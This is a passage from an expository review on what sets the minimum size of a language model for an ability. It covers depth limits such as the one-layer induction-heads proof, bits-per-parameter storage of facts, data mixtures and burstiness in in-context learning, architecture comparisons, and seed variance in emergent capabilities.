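The minimum size for an ability is the size of the smallest model that can have it after the best training. Worked solutions are legitimate training text whoever wrote them, so a small model that learned from a large one still counts as evidence that the small size is enough. VibeThinker, for example, has 1.5 billion parameters and solves its exam problems without help from a teacher model while it works. A large model may still have been needed to acquire the ability first, but that is a separate question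 from whether a small model can have it.

The objection does support a different claim, that nobody could have produced the small model without first building a large one. If the student would not have learned to solve the problems from a smaller teacher, the teacher's size was a cause of the student's ability. People could in principle write the same solutions by hand, which would make the large teacher a convenience, but they might never write enough of them.

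The evidence on this varies with the ability. Muckatira and colleagues avoided using a teacher model by filtering existing text. Ouyang and colleagues used human ratings to train their 1.3-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. VibeThinker was trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning, so its final scores do not measure how well it would have done without distillation. High scores on exams that give credit only for the correct number are hard to reconcile with the possibility, which Muckatira and colleagues take from earlier research, that student models copy a teacher's style without its reasoning.

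### Depth and the number of successive steps

None of these small models shows how far the minimum could fall. A lower limit has to come from something a small model cannot do, however it is trained. One candidate is carrying out more than a certain number of calculations in succession.

Wei and colleagues offer a natural intuition for why some abilities might need a large model, which is that some tasks require many sequential steps. A transformer with L layers produces each token in L successive stages, and later layers can use the results of earlier ones but not the reverse. Making the layers wider lets the model do more at each stage but doesn't add stages. If a task has l steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a layer can complete only a fixed number of them, then the number of layers must grow in proportion to l.

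This argument is not a proof, because a task may have a shortcut. For example, following a chain of 16 links seems to take 16 steps, but five stages are enough. In the first stage, the model finds where every position's link leads, all at once. In the second, it combines each link with the link at its destination, which gives jumps of two links. Repeating this gives jumps of 4, 8 and 16 links.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, rule out all shortcuts for one simple task. The model has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that came after it. Given A B C A, it should output B. Language models do this constantly when they repeat a name or continue a pattern, using attention heads known as induction heads.

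Let h be the number of attention heads, m the width of the representation each head works with, p the number of bits of precision, and n the length of the input. The theorem states that a one-layer transformer can always solve the task only if

h × m × p ≥ (n − 1)/(2C),

where C is a constant. The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has k secret bits, and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice may send Bob one message, after which he must name her ith bit. Since she doesn't know i, her message has to distinguish all 2ᵏ possible strings of bits, so it needs at least k bits.

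A one-layer transformer would let them do this as follows:

1. They form the input e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … eₖ fₖ ?, which has n = 2k + 1 tokens. The f tokens are Alice's bits. Bob sets eᵢ to "?" and every other e to 0.
2. The last token is "?", and the only earlier "?" comes just before Alice's ith bit. The correct output is therefore that bit.
3. Each head computes a weighted average over the input tokens. Alice can calculate her tokens' share of the average without knowing Bob's number, because in a single layer it depends only on her own tokens, their positions and the final "?".
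4. She sends Bob this share for every head, which takes C × h × m × p bits. Bob adds the share of his own tokens and reads off the answer.

If the transformer always answers correctly, the message must have at least k bits, which gives the inequality. The argument fails with a second layer. The first layer can copy each token's identity into the next token, and the second can then look for a token whose predecessor was "?". Alice can no longer calculate her share in advance, because her tokens now carry information about Bob's.

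A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length. When the input grows from a thousand tokens to a million, the precision that two layers need roughly doubles, while the minimum product of heads, width and precision for one layer becomes a thousand times larger.

The theorem concerns long inputs. A single layer with 32 heads, a width of 1,000 and 16-bit numbers has h × m × p = 512,000, so the theorem does not rule out its doing the task even for inputs of 100,000 tokens. But training may fail well before the theoretical limit. Sanford and colleagues mention that Bietti and colleagues could train two-layer transformers to do the task in experiments but had difficulty with one-layer ones.

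*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a similar limit on one-layer transformers for recognising correctly nested brackets. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) considers a harder induction task, in which the model must match the last k symbols rather than only the last one. Earlier work did this for every k with three layers, and the new construction uses two. Better constructions can reduce the number of layers known to be enough, but not below a proven limit. For longer chains of links, Sanford and colleagues cite a proof that, if a conjecture about parallel computing is true, the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of the chain's length.

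These minimums apply to the number of layers and imply very little about the number of parameters. A two-layer transformer that solves the induction task can have very few parameters. All the GPT-3 models have more than two layers, so the theorem cannot explain why only some of them could add numbers.

### Writing down intermediate steps

A transformer that writes before it answers can exceed its own depth. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers. A model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can therefore use up to

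L × (T + 1)

layers in succession. With 12 layers, that is 12 for an immediate answer and 1,200 after 99 written tokens.

The two-layer solution to the induction task shows how this works. Suppose the input lists the links A B, B C and C D in that order and ends with A. The model finds the earlier A and writes B. It then finds the most recent earlier B, which begins the link B C, and writes C. One more pass gives D. The model can follow only one link at a time, but it has now followed three, and with a longer list it could continue for as long as it had room to write.

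Writing out intermediate steps makes multi-digit addition easier for a model, because it can work out one column and write down the carry before starting the next. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nye and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA models to write these steps for eight-digit sums. The steps helped models with 40 million parameters or more, whereas GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters for four- and five-digit sums when it answered from examples in the prompt. Some of that difference is due to fine-tuning rather than the written steps.

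Writing out intermediate steps helps only if the model can produce the right ones. It did not improve LaMDA's addition below 40 million parameters, and chain-of-thought prompting without fine-tuning helped LaMDA only at a far larger size. Written steps ease the limit set by a model's depth, but a model may still be too small or too poorly matched in its training to use them.

Looping, which runs a model's layers repeatedly, lets the model perform more successive steps without generating more text. The Ouro model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 0.3 per cent on the 2025 AIME when its layers ran once, 25 per cent when they ran twice and 46 per cent when they ran four times. The developers had trained it to use four loops, so the single-loop score understates what a model trained for one pass could do. Performance declined beyond five loops.

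### How many facts a model can store

The need to store facts sets a firmer lower limit on parameters. A rule such as addition covers any number of cases, but arbitrary facts can't be derived from one another, so a model that answers without outside help has to store each one.

A fact with V equally likely values contains log₂ V bits of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies of up to 20 million people so that they could count the bits exactly. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits. Adding the birth city, university, subject and employer brings the total to about 47 bits per person. The sixth attribute, the city where the person worked, added nothing because the employer determined it.

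They trained models of many sizes from scratch on these biographies and used how well each model predicted them to calculate how many bits it must have stored. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in different wording, models of different depths and widths stored about 2 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, the figure was about 1 bit. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Adding irrelevant text to the training data could reduce capacity much further, so few models trained on ordinary web text are likely to reach the 2-bit maximum.

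Later estimates differ because they measure different things:

- Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences of tokens and counted every reduction in uncertainty, whether or not anyone could extract the information by asking a question. Doubling the numerical precision raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.
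- Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers that memorised random answers.

*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect storage to grow in proportion to parameters. It studies a single d × d table of weights that must link each of p inputs to the right one of p outputs. Each link takes log p bits and the table has d² parameters, so the paper measures how full the table is in bits per parameter, p log p/d².

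Song and Ye also show how a rule can reduce the need for storage. They trained transformers on half of the possible division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a prime p, as hours do on a clock. For p = 113, memorising the answers to the training problems takes about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters at the capacity they measured. The smallest models that learned the task had slightly fewer parameters than this, and they answered the other half of the problems almost perfectly. Storing all the answers would have taken about twice as many parameters, so the models must have learned something more compact than a list.

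The same distinction appears in much larger models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a preprint from Pine AI, tested language models on obscure facts that they could not work out by reasoning, such as the year a particular museum opened. Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of size, and size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number used for each token, as one would expect if facts take up storage.

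Li contrasts this with the "Densing Law", the finding that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance on standard tests halves about every 3.5 months. If factual knowledge had followed the same trend, models of a given size would have gained 1.3 percentage points a month on Li's questions. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, which Li could not distinguish from zero. Better training has therefore improved the reasoning of small models, but apparently has not enabled them to store more obscure facts.

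Li removed questions that a less capable reference model got right and a more capable one got wrong, judging them ambiguous. This filter makes scores rise more regularly with capability, so it probably exaggerates the relationship with size. It is less likely to explain why newer models of the same size did no better. Li also cites a comparison by Kandpal and colleagues of models in the BLOOM family, where accuracy on rare facts followed the logarithm of size even more closely.

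### A billion facts

Suppose that a developer wants a model to know 10⁹ unrelated facts, each of them one of about a million equally likely possibilities. A choice among a million takes about 20 bits, so the total is 2 × 10¹⁰ bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model needs

(2 × 10¹⁰)/2 = 10¹⁰ parameters,

or 10 billion. The answer changes with the assumed capacity.

| Assumption | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
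|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 | 10 billion |
| 100 exposures to each fact | 1 | 20 billion |
| Parameters rounded to 4 bits after full training | 0.7 | 29 billion |
| Capacity measured on random tokens | 3.6 | 5.6 billion |
| Every bit of a 16-bit parameter stores facts | 16 | 1.25 billion |

The figures in the first four rows come from experiments, and a better design or training method might improve on them. The figure in the last row is an absolute minimum for models with 16-bit parameters. A model with N such parameters can be in at most 2^(16N) different states. There are 2^(2 × 10¹⁰) possible sets of facts, and a model that answers every question correctly must be in a different state for each set. N must therefore be at least (2 × 10¹⁰)/16, or 1.25 billion, however the model is trained.

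This limit disappears if the model can look the facts up. The answers would occupy 2.5 gigabytes in a database, plus space for the names needed to find them, and the model would only have to write a suitable query and read the result. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a Spanish-language model for computer security with 42 million parameters. Its developers trained it to query public databases of software vulnerabilities, which a model of that size could not memorise. The system as a whole still has to store the same number of bits, but the size of the language model no longer determines how many facts the system can supply.

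Tools can replace calculation as well as memory. *T1* (2025) argues that if a model must check whether a + b = c, where a and b can each take M values, the information it has to memorise grows with M³ without a tool and falls to zero if it can use a calculator. For numbers below 1,000, there are about 2 billion combinations. The M³ figure seems to describe a learner that stores every case separately. It cannot be the minimum capacity for the task, because a short program can check sums of any length.

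### Minimum size relative to a task, an architecture and tools

The minimum size a language model needs depends on the task, the architecture and the tools available. For example, a transformer with 16-bit parameters and no access to outside information needs at least 1.25 billion parameters to answer questions about a billion unrelated 20-bit facts. At the capacity Allen-Zhu and Li measured, roughly 2 bits per parameter, it needs about 10 billion, but that figure doesn't apply to all language models or all factual questions. Similarly, a transformer needs at least two layers for induction on very long inputs, unless its single layer grows with the input.

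Where such a minimum exists, scale is a cause as well as a necessary condition, because shrinking the model from 10 billion parameters to 1 billion would make it lose some of the facts however it was trained. Giving the model a database would remove the minimum, and the same reduction in size might then not change its answers.

The storage limit does not explain a sudden jump very well. A model with half the necessary parameters can still store about half the facts, so its score should rise gradually with size. A jump would need another cause, such as a test that requires many facts at once. The depth limit could produce a sharper change, since one more layer can make an impractical task easy. But the known proofs apply to models far shallower than those in which researchers first reported emergent abilities.

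The evidence does not establish a minimum size for reasoning near the 2022 thresholds, but it does suggest that skills and facts require very different numbers of parameters. Although VibeThinker matches R1 at competition mathematics, Xu and colleagues acknowledge a considerable gap between small and large models in general knowledge. They expect better methods to close this gap, but if Li's measurements are right, a model as small as VibeThinker will have to retrieve much of the information that R1 stores in its parameters from an outside source.

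## Whether size suffices without the right data and architecture

Researchers test whether a large size is enough for an ability by keeping a model's size fixed and changing its training data or architecture.

### In-context learning from artificial data

GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed its architecture or training objective for this. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked whether the statistics of ordinary language were responsible. Language is bursty, meaning that a word that is rare overall, such as a surname, often occurs several times close together. It also has a few very common words and many rare ones, and some words change meaning with context. The researchers made artificial training data in which they could vary each of these properties.

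The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each character has a number as its label. A training sequence shows eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the model must predict. In the basic setup, a character keeps the same label throughout training. The model can therefore succeed either by memorising every character's label in its parameters or by finding the same character earlier in the sequence and copying its label.

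In a bursty sequence, the character in the ninth image has already appeared three times. Another character also appears three times, so copying the most common label does not work. In a non-bursty sequence, the characters are chosen at random from 1,600. The ninth has about a 0.5 per cent chance of having appeared among the first eight, so the model gains almost nothing by using the earlier images.

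Two tests show which method a trained model uses:

- **In-context learning.** The sequence contains two characters that were not in the training data, with four examples of each. Their labels are 0 and 1, assigned at random for each sequence, so memorised labels are useless. Guessing between the two gets half the answers right.
- **Memorised labels.** The characters and labels are those used in training, but the last character has not appeared earlier in the sequence. Guessing is right about once in 1,600 attempts.

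The standard model was a transformer with 12 layers and about 830,000 parameters. When the researchers raised the proportion of bursty sequences, in-context learning improved and memorisation got worse. With 90 per cent of sequences bursty, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same two effects. In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of characters. Rotating and flipping the images to make 12,800 characters improved it further. Some characters look the same when rotated and so ended up with several labels, which may have contributed to the improvement.

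Chan and colleagues also directly tested the effect of changing labels. They gave each character several possible labels and picked one at random to use throughout each sequence, much as an ambiguous word usually keeps one meaning within a document. More labels per character led to more in-context learning. So did more variation among the drawings of a character, which surprised the researchers because it made the task harder. The variation evidently hampered memorisation more than it did matching one drawing with another.

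In these experiments the models did one thing at the expense of the other, whereas large language models both remember facts and learn from prompts. Chan and colleagues got both from one model by making some characters much more common than others, following a Zipfian distribution:

p(x) ∝ 1/x^α.

Here x is a character's rank, with 1 for the most common, and α sets how unequal the frequencies are. At α = 0, all characters are equally common. At α = 1, with 12,800 characters, the most common one accounts for about 10 per cent of the data, the ten most common for 29 per cent, and the thousandth for 0.01 per cent. Models trained at α = 0 learned in context but did not memorise. Models trained at higher α memorised the ten most common characters better but learned less well in context. At α = 1, models did well on both tests. In natural languages, α is also about 1, though Chan and colleagues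 warn that the best value may depend on the training setup.

Only the data varied in these experiments, so in this comparison the data is the cause of in-context learning and size is an enabling condition. A small model was enough, with about 1/200,000 as many parameters as GPT-3. But choosing between two labels is far easier than what GPT-3 does with its prompts. The data experiments also used only one size of transformer, so they leave open whether a larger one could develop in-context learning from less bursty data.

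### Recurrent networks on the same data

A transformer can look back at every earlier token. A recurrent network reads the tokens one at a time and keeps only a fixed-size summary, which it updates at each step. The LSTM is a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer. Chan and colleagues trained a transformer, an LSTM and a simpler recurrent network on the same data, with either 2 or 12 layers. They tried 15 combinations of training settings for each design and depth, or 90 runs in all.

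No recurrent network beat chance at in-context learning. The transformers memorised labels as well as the recurrent networks or slightly better, so a preference for memorisation does not explain the recurrent networks' failure. The models were only roughly the same size. At 12 layers, the LSTM had 628,000 parameters and the transformer had 831,000. At two layers, they had 298,000 and 332,000.

*Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) repeated the test with 13 architectures and 1,512 training runs. No architecture learned in context when none of the sequences were bursty. Recurrent networks again failed on average, even when every sequence was bursty. But the best runs of all three recurrent designs succeeded when at least 90 per cent of the sequences were bursty, and one design's best run succeeded at 50 per cent. Lee and colleagues attribute these successes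 to lucky training settings.

Attention is therefore not necessary for this ability, but it makes success much more likely, which makes it a cause in Cheng and Novick's sense. Architecture and data also partly compensated for each other. A transformer built like Meta's Llama 2 learned in context reliably when 50 per cent of the sequences were bursty, while one built like GPT-2 needed 90 per cent. Lee and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how the two designs represent a token's position.

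### How often a verb must appear

Chan and colleagues used artificial data that is very different from real text. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment on English Wikipedia in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*. They trained BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, and tested whether it made verbs agree with their subjects. For example, it should prefer "adds" to "add" in "The section ___ nothing".

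The researchers chose 60 verbs and removed every sentence containing them from the training text. They then put sentences back so that the singular and plural forms of each verb appeared n times each, and trained nine models with values of n from 1 to 10,000. The models had the same number of parameters, and their training texts differed in size by less than 1 per cent. Their general ability to fill in missing words was almost identical, at 59.91 per cent for n = 1 and 59.96 per cent for n = 10,000.

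Errors on the 60 verbs fell steadily as n rose, with no single jump. BERT needs an estimated 10 to 100 examples of a verb before it can tell whether a form is singular or plural, so the threshold is only a loose one.

BERT seems to have learned the agreement rule from other verbs but could not apply it to a verb whose forms it did not know. The team trained small classifiers to read grammatical number from BERT's internal representations. The classifier for subjects worked equally well at every verb frequency, while the one for verbs improved as the verbs became more frequent. The two classifiers' combined errors came close to BERT's own error rate. BERT also handled most combinations of subject and verb that had never occurred together in training, with an error rate of 8.8 per cent on natural sentences, against 3.3 per cent for combinations it had seen.

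To test the effect of relative frequency, the researchers trained further models with 100 or 1,000 examples of one form and between 1 and 10,000 of the other. BERT wrongly predicted the competing form more often as that form became more common. The classifier could still recover the correct number from the representation, so the information was present but BERT's predictions did not reliably reflect it.

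### Jumps from the data mixture

In the verb experiment, changing the data at a fixed model size had a gradual effect. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a sharper effect with invented biographies. They trained every model on 32 billion tokens, so models of the same size used the same compute, and changed only the share of biographies in the text.

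A model with 70 million parameters, trained on text that included biographies of 320,000 people, recalled almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 10 to 25 per cent of the text. Its accuracy began to climb only when their share passed 30 per cent. A model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies stayed near zero accuracy up to a share of 30 per cent, then reached 80 per cent accuracy at a share of 40 per cent. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps. The jumps also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them.

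A larger share also means that the model sees each biography more often, which could have explained the better recall. Gu and colleagues tested this by training the 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer with a 20 per cent share. It saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none. In the shorter runs, models with a 40 per cent share were already learning biographies after seeing each one only about 400 times, so the proportion mattered as well as the count.

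Gu and colleagues derive the threshold from the idea, mentioned earlier, that training spends a model's limited capacity wherever it lowers the loss most. Let M be that capacity, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and suppose that the loss on web text follows

loss = F + A/M^α,

where F is a floor and A and α are positive constants. An extra unit of capacity then lowers the web loss by about αA/M^(α+1), which counts for a fraction 1 − r of the total if biographies make up a share r of the text. Spending that unit on biographies lowers the total loss by r × p, where p is how often a given fact comes up within them. Biographies are worth learning only if

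r × p > (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1).

The right-hand side shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model gains less from each additional unit of capacity used for web text. The minimum frequency for learning a fact should therefore fall in proportion to 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.283 from measurements of web loss and found 1.152. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

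A developer can thus get a small model across the same threshold either by raising the share of biographies in the training data or by adding parameters. The theory assumes a learner that makes the best use of its capacity, and the biographies are far more uniform than real knowledge. Gu and colleagues think that in a varied collection such as Wikipedia, the thresholds for individual facts would blur into a smoother curve. They also found a similar jump in a simple mathematical skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points, so the effect is not confined to recalling facts.

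### Larger models without attention

If size can make up for a rare kind of data, it might also make up for a missing architectural feature, but the evidence is mixed. *Zoology* (2023) compared transformers with gated convolutions, which have no attention, at three matched sizes. The table gives the perplexity gap between attention and the closest alternative (lower perplexity is better).

| Parameters | Perplexity gap in favour of attention |
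|---|---|
| 70 million | 2.14 |
| 160 million | 0.59 |
| 360 million | 0.35 |

On average, 82 per cent of the gap came from associative recall, the ability to use a cue to retrieve earlier text. For example, if a text has mentioned Tim Rice, a model should predict "Rice" when "Tim" appears again. The shrinking gap suggests that size can make up for much of the missing attention. But perplexity falls as any model grows, which would narrow the gap even without better recall, and three sizes are too few to show whether it would ever close. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), a preprint, models with a fixed amount of memory still had a loss 0.12 to 0.22 higher than models with ordinary attention on rare word pairs that had already appeared in the text, which means that ordinary attention typically gave the right word a probability 13 to 25 per cent higher.

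In another case, extra size did not seem to help. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) compared transformers of 9.5 million parameters with an LSTM of 5.3 million at fitting a line to examples in the prompt. The LSTM did worse, and in preliminary experiments enlarging it made no substantial difference. Predictions read from the first of its ten layers were as good as those from the last, so there is little reason to expect more layers to help. The preliminary experiments are, however, weak evidence about much larger LSTMs.

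A simple calculation shows where size could help a recurrent network and where it must run out. A summary of d numbers, each stored with b bits, holds at most d × b bits. To recall N unrelated associations of k bits each, the network needs

d × b ≥ N × k.

Storing a thousand 20-bit associations takes 1,250 numbers of 16 bits each, and storing ten thousand takes 12,500. A large enough recurrent network could hold everything in a text of any given length, but no fixed size is enough for texts of every length. Attention instead uses stored representations that grow with the text.

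In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, a preprint with small experiments, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a bound of this kind to argue that capability depends on how a model can access earlier text and not on scale. Their recurrent model kept a summary of 64 numbers and failed at exact recall 99.4 per cent of the time. With one attention layer added, it made no errors, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this layer also gave the model much more memory. The result supports the claim that recall requires enough memory to hold the associations, though a larger summary might have provided it at that length. On a harder task that combined recall with keeping track of changes, only the model with both recurrence and attention succeeded on every seed. One run of the purely recurrent model also succeeded, so there too the architecture affected how reliably training worked.

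### Why no fixed share belongs to scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that compute and architecture do not contribute independently to results. There may therefore be no definite answer to how much of a result each one produced.

In one study, researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale because its loss fell faster as compute increased. Most of the later refinements they tested, such as different activation functions and ways of encoding position, gave about the same small saving at every scale.

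The growth follows from the way loss depends on compute C. Suppose that the loss above its floor is a/C^j for the LSTM and b/C^k for the transformer, with k larger than j. If the LSTM needs g times as much compute to match a transformer trained with C, then

a/(gC)^j = b/C^k, and so g = (a/b)^(1/j) × C^(k/j − 1).

With equal exponents, g is a constant. With k larger than j, it keeps growing as C rises.

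In an invented example, a transformer trained with 10¹⁶ operations matches an LSTM trained with 10 times as much compute, and one trained with 10²⁰ operations matches an LSTM trained with 100 times as much. A developer who starts with an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ operations switches to a transformer and raises compute to 10²⁰. The new model matches an LSTM trained with 10²² operations, a millionfold gain. The share of that gain credited to each change depends on which change comes first.

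| Order | Gain from architecture | Gain from compute | Compute's share, in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture first | 10 | 100,000 | 5/6 |
| Compute first | 100 | 10,000 | 4/6 |

No property of the final model makes either order correct. If the transformer's advantage had been 10 at every scale, compute's share would have been 4/5 in either order.

Published estimates of how much each improvement in method contributed face the same difficulty. *Algorithmic progress in language models (2024)*, an analysis of 230 models, treated the transformer as a sevenfold reduction in the compute required, out of a total reduction of about 20,000-fold, or 20 per cent on a logarithmic scale. It noted that this could be too low if the transformer also helps developers use more compute productively. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their own results to 2023 levels of compute and found that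 the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a 352-fold reduction out of 3,360-fold, or 72 per cent on the same scale. They estimate that at about 10¹⁶ operations, all the improvements together may have reduced the compute required only 20-fold.

The exact figures for 2023 deserve little confidence. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would greatly change the result. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. The measured increase from 7.9 to 29 does not depend on the extrapolation, and it shows that the value of the architecture varied with scale over the range tested.

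An ability that is either present or absent can't be divided among its causes. The in-context learning that Chan and colleagues observed required both burstiness and many rare characters, so it makes no sense to attribute half of it to each. The same applies to the invented models above, which needed both a large size and sums in their training text.

### Whether larger corpora bring the needed data with them

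A defender of scale can accept this and reply that developers do not usually have to design the right data. Ordinary language is bursty, with many rare words and ambiguous meanings, and collecting more of it brings in more examples of everything. In that case, scale would cause the other conditions as well, and the data would mediate its effect.

This reply is clearly right that burstiness cannot explain why the larger GPT-3 models were better at in-context learning, since models of every size learned from text with the same statistics. Within that family, the data made in-context learning possible, but the differences in ability came from size.

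The claim that a larger corpus supplies missing data is harder to defend, because it is true of only some properties of the data. Suppose a developer collects ten times as much text of exactly the same kind.

| Property of the training text | Effect of ten times as much text |
|---|---|
| Number of examples of a rare verb | ten times as many |
| Number of different rare words | rises |
| Ratio of a verb's singular to plural forms | unchanged |
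| Proportion of bursty passages | unchanged |
| Share of biographies in the mixture | unchanged |

A verb that appeared 3 times would now appear about 30 times, and the 2021 experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that could be enough for BERT to learn its forms. The number of training tokens would then be a cause of the ability, because it raises the verb's frequency. The extra text would not help with errors that arise because one form is much more common than the other. It would also do little for a small model whose training text contains too low a share of biographies, if the 16-fold longer training run is a guide. More parameters would help such a model, so the reply can hold for one measure of scale but not another.

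In practice, larger corpora are also broader, because developers run out of one kind of text and turn to others. Adding Persian text to an English corpus might well give a model a new ability, but it makes the corpus both larger and broader. A developer could add the Persian without enlarging the corpus by removing some of the English. To test the effect of size alone, a researcher would have to compare random samples of different sizes from the same corpus. Extra breadth can also make a corpus worse, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that ever larger datasets may force developers to accept lower-quality text.

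More text can even reduce how much a model learns. Gu and colleagues trained a model of 410 million parameters on web text mixed with biographies of 1.28 million people, and it recalled almost none of the biographies. When they kept a random quarter of the biographies and repeated each one more often, accuracy rose to 23.5 per cent. Accuracy reached 39.8 per cent when they kept 56 per cent of the biographies, but fell back to almost zero when they kept 62.5 per cent, because each biography again appeared too rarely.

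## Why models of the same size differ

Two models with the same size, architecture and training text can have different abilities if they were trained with different random seeds. Most scaling curves cannot show this, because developers usually train only one model at each size. If a smaller model fails a test and a larger one passes it, the curve does not show whether other runs at those sizes would have had the same results.

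Chance differences between single runs are easy to mistake for real effects. In a later paper from the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu reports that the random starting parameters or the order of the data can shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 per cent in models with 1.3 billion parameters. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on datasets of four sizes. With one seed, the error rate fell from 4.9 to 3.5 per cent as the dataset grew. When the team repeated the experiment with three new seeds, the average error rate was about 4 per cent at every size.

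The seed matters far more when scores fall into two separate groups, because it then affects whether a model has the ability at all. A distribution of scores is bimodal if it has two peaks with few scores between them. For example, if half of the models score close to 0 and the other half close to 100, the average is about 50, but no model scores near 50.

Pre-training loss varies little between models that differ only in their random seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates from five runs that the loss of a 300-million-parameter model has a standard deviation of about 0.008 between seeds. A difference of that size changes the typical probability of the correct token by less than 1 per cent.

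### Adding longer numbers than in training

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* provides the most detailed evidence of bimodal results. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on addition. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so a model had to learn a method that worked on longer sums than it had seen. To make this easier, the prompts marked each digit's position, and the models wrote their answers backwards so that they could work out each carry before they needed it. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

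The researchers trained 200 models at each size, changing only the random seed. They enlarged the models in two ways. In one series, they kept six layers and varied the number of attention heads per layer from 1 to 12. In the other, they kept eight heads per layer and varied the number of layers from 1 to 12.

At the smallest size in each series, every model failed. Highly successful runs first appeared at two heads per layer in one series and at three layers in the other, though most runs at those sizes still failed. As the models grew further, the share of runs scoring above 20 per cent and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high at a single size.

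Zhao and colleagues define the minimum capacity for the task as the size at which successful runs first appear. To locate it, they measured how far the scores at each size would have to move to match those at the largest size. This distance fell sharply at two heads and at three layers. The boundary depends somewhat on what counts as success, because an appendix lists the two-layer models among those with the most clearly divided scores.

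Two hundred failures don't prove that success is impossible. If each run had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, all 200 would fail about 13 per cent of the time. The experiment also used only one training recipe.

The two minimums correspond to very different numbers of parameters. A transformer with layers of the usual proportions has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary. Each head adds 64 to the width in these models, which gives the following estimates:

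| Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Parameters | Highly successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 128 | 1.2 million | some |
| 2 | 8 | 512 | 6.3 million | none |
| 3 | 8 | 512 | 9.4 million | some |

The two-layer models had about five times as many parameters as the narrow six-layer ones, but only the six-layer models had any highly successful runs. The minimum needed for this task therefore depends on a model's shape as well as its number of parameters.

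Depth limited performance in a second task, in which models had to count from one number to another. Zhao and colleagues trained them on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds at each size. One-layer models of every width counted almost perfectly at the training length, but all failed at 60. As four-layer models got wider, the proportion of successful runs fell over part of the range and then rose again, while the successful runs kept getting better.

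Exact-match scoring can create jumps, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed, and it might also create two clusters. The researchers therefore scored each answer by the loss on its worst token and averaged over the test problems:

error = average of [largest value of −ln p(token) in the answer].

This error changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change. The addition results still formed two clusters, so the scoring rule alone cannot explain the split.

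With so many runs, the researchers could also draw the curve that someone with one model per size would have seen. In the counting task, the runs with seed 93 produced a sudden jump, while those with seed 205 produced a nearly straight line. The shared seed does not explain either shape, because models of different sizes need different numbers of starting parameters, so the same seed gives them unrelated starting points.

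### Relearning a multiple-choice exam

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a published model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the parameters in its last attention layer and output stage with random values, then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random values each time.

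When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the text, most models scored close to zero. They fell below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because they did not produce answers in the required format. At 10 per cent, the models split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at chance or better. Above 20 per cent, all 80 models scored around chance or better. The larger version, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so consistently at 10 per cent.

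The split at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss on the exam answers, and a statistical test showed that so clear a split was unlikely to arise by chance from a distribution with one peak. Loss on the training text had only one peak across the same number of seeds, so it did not show the split.

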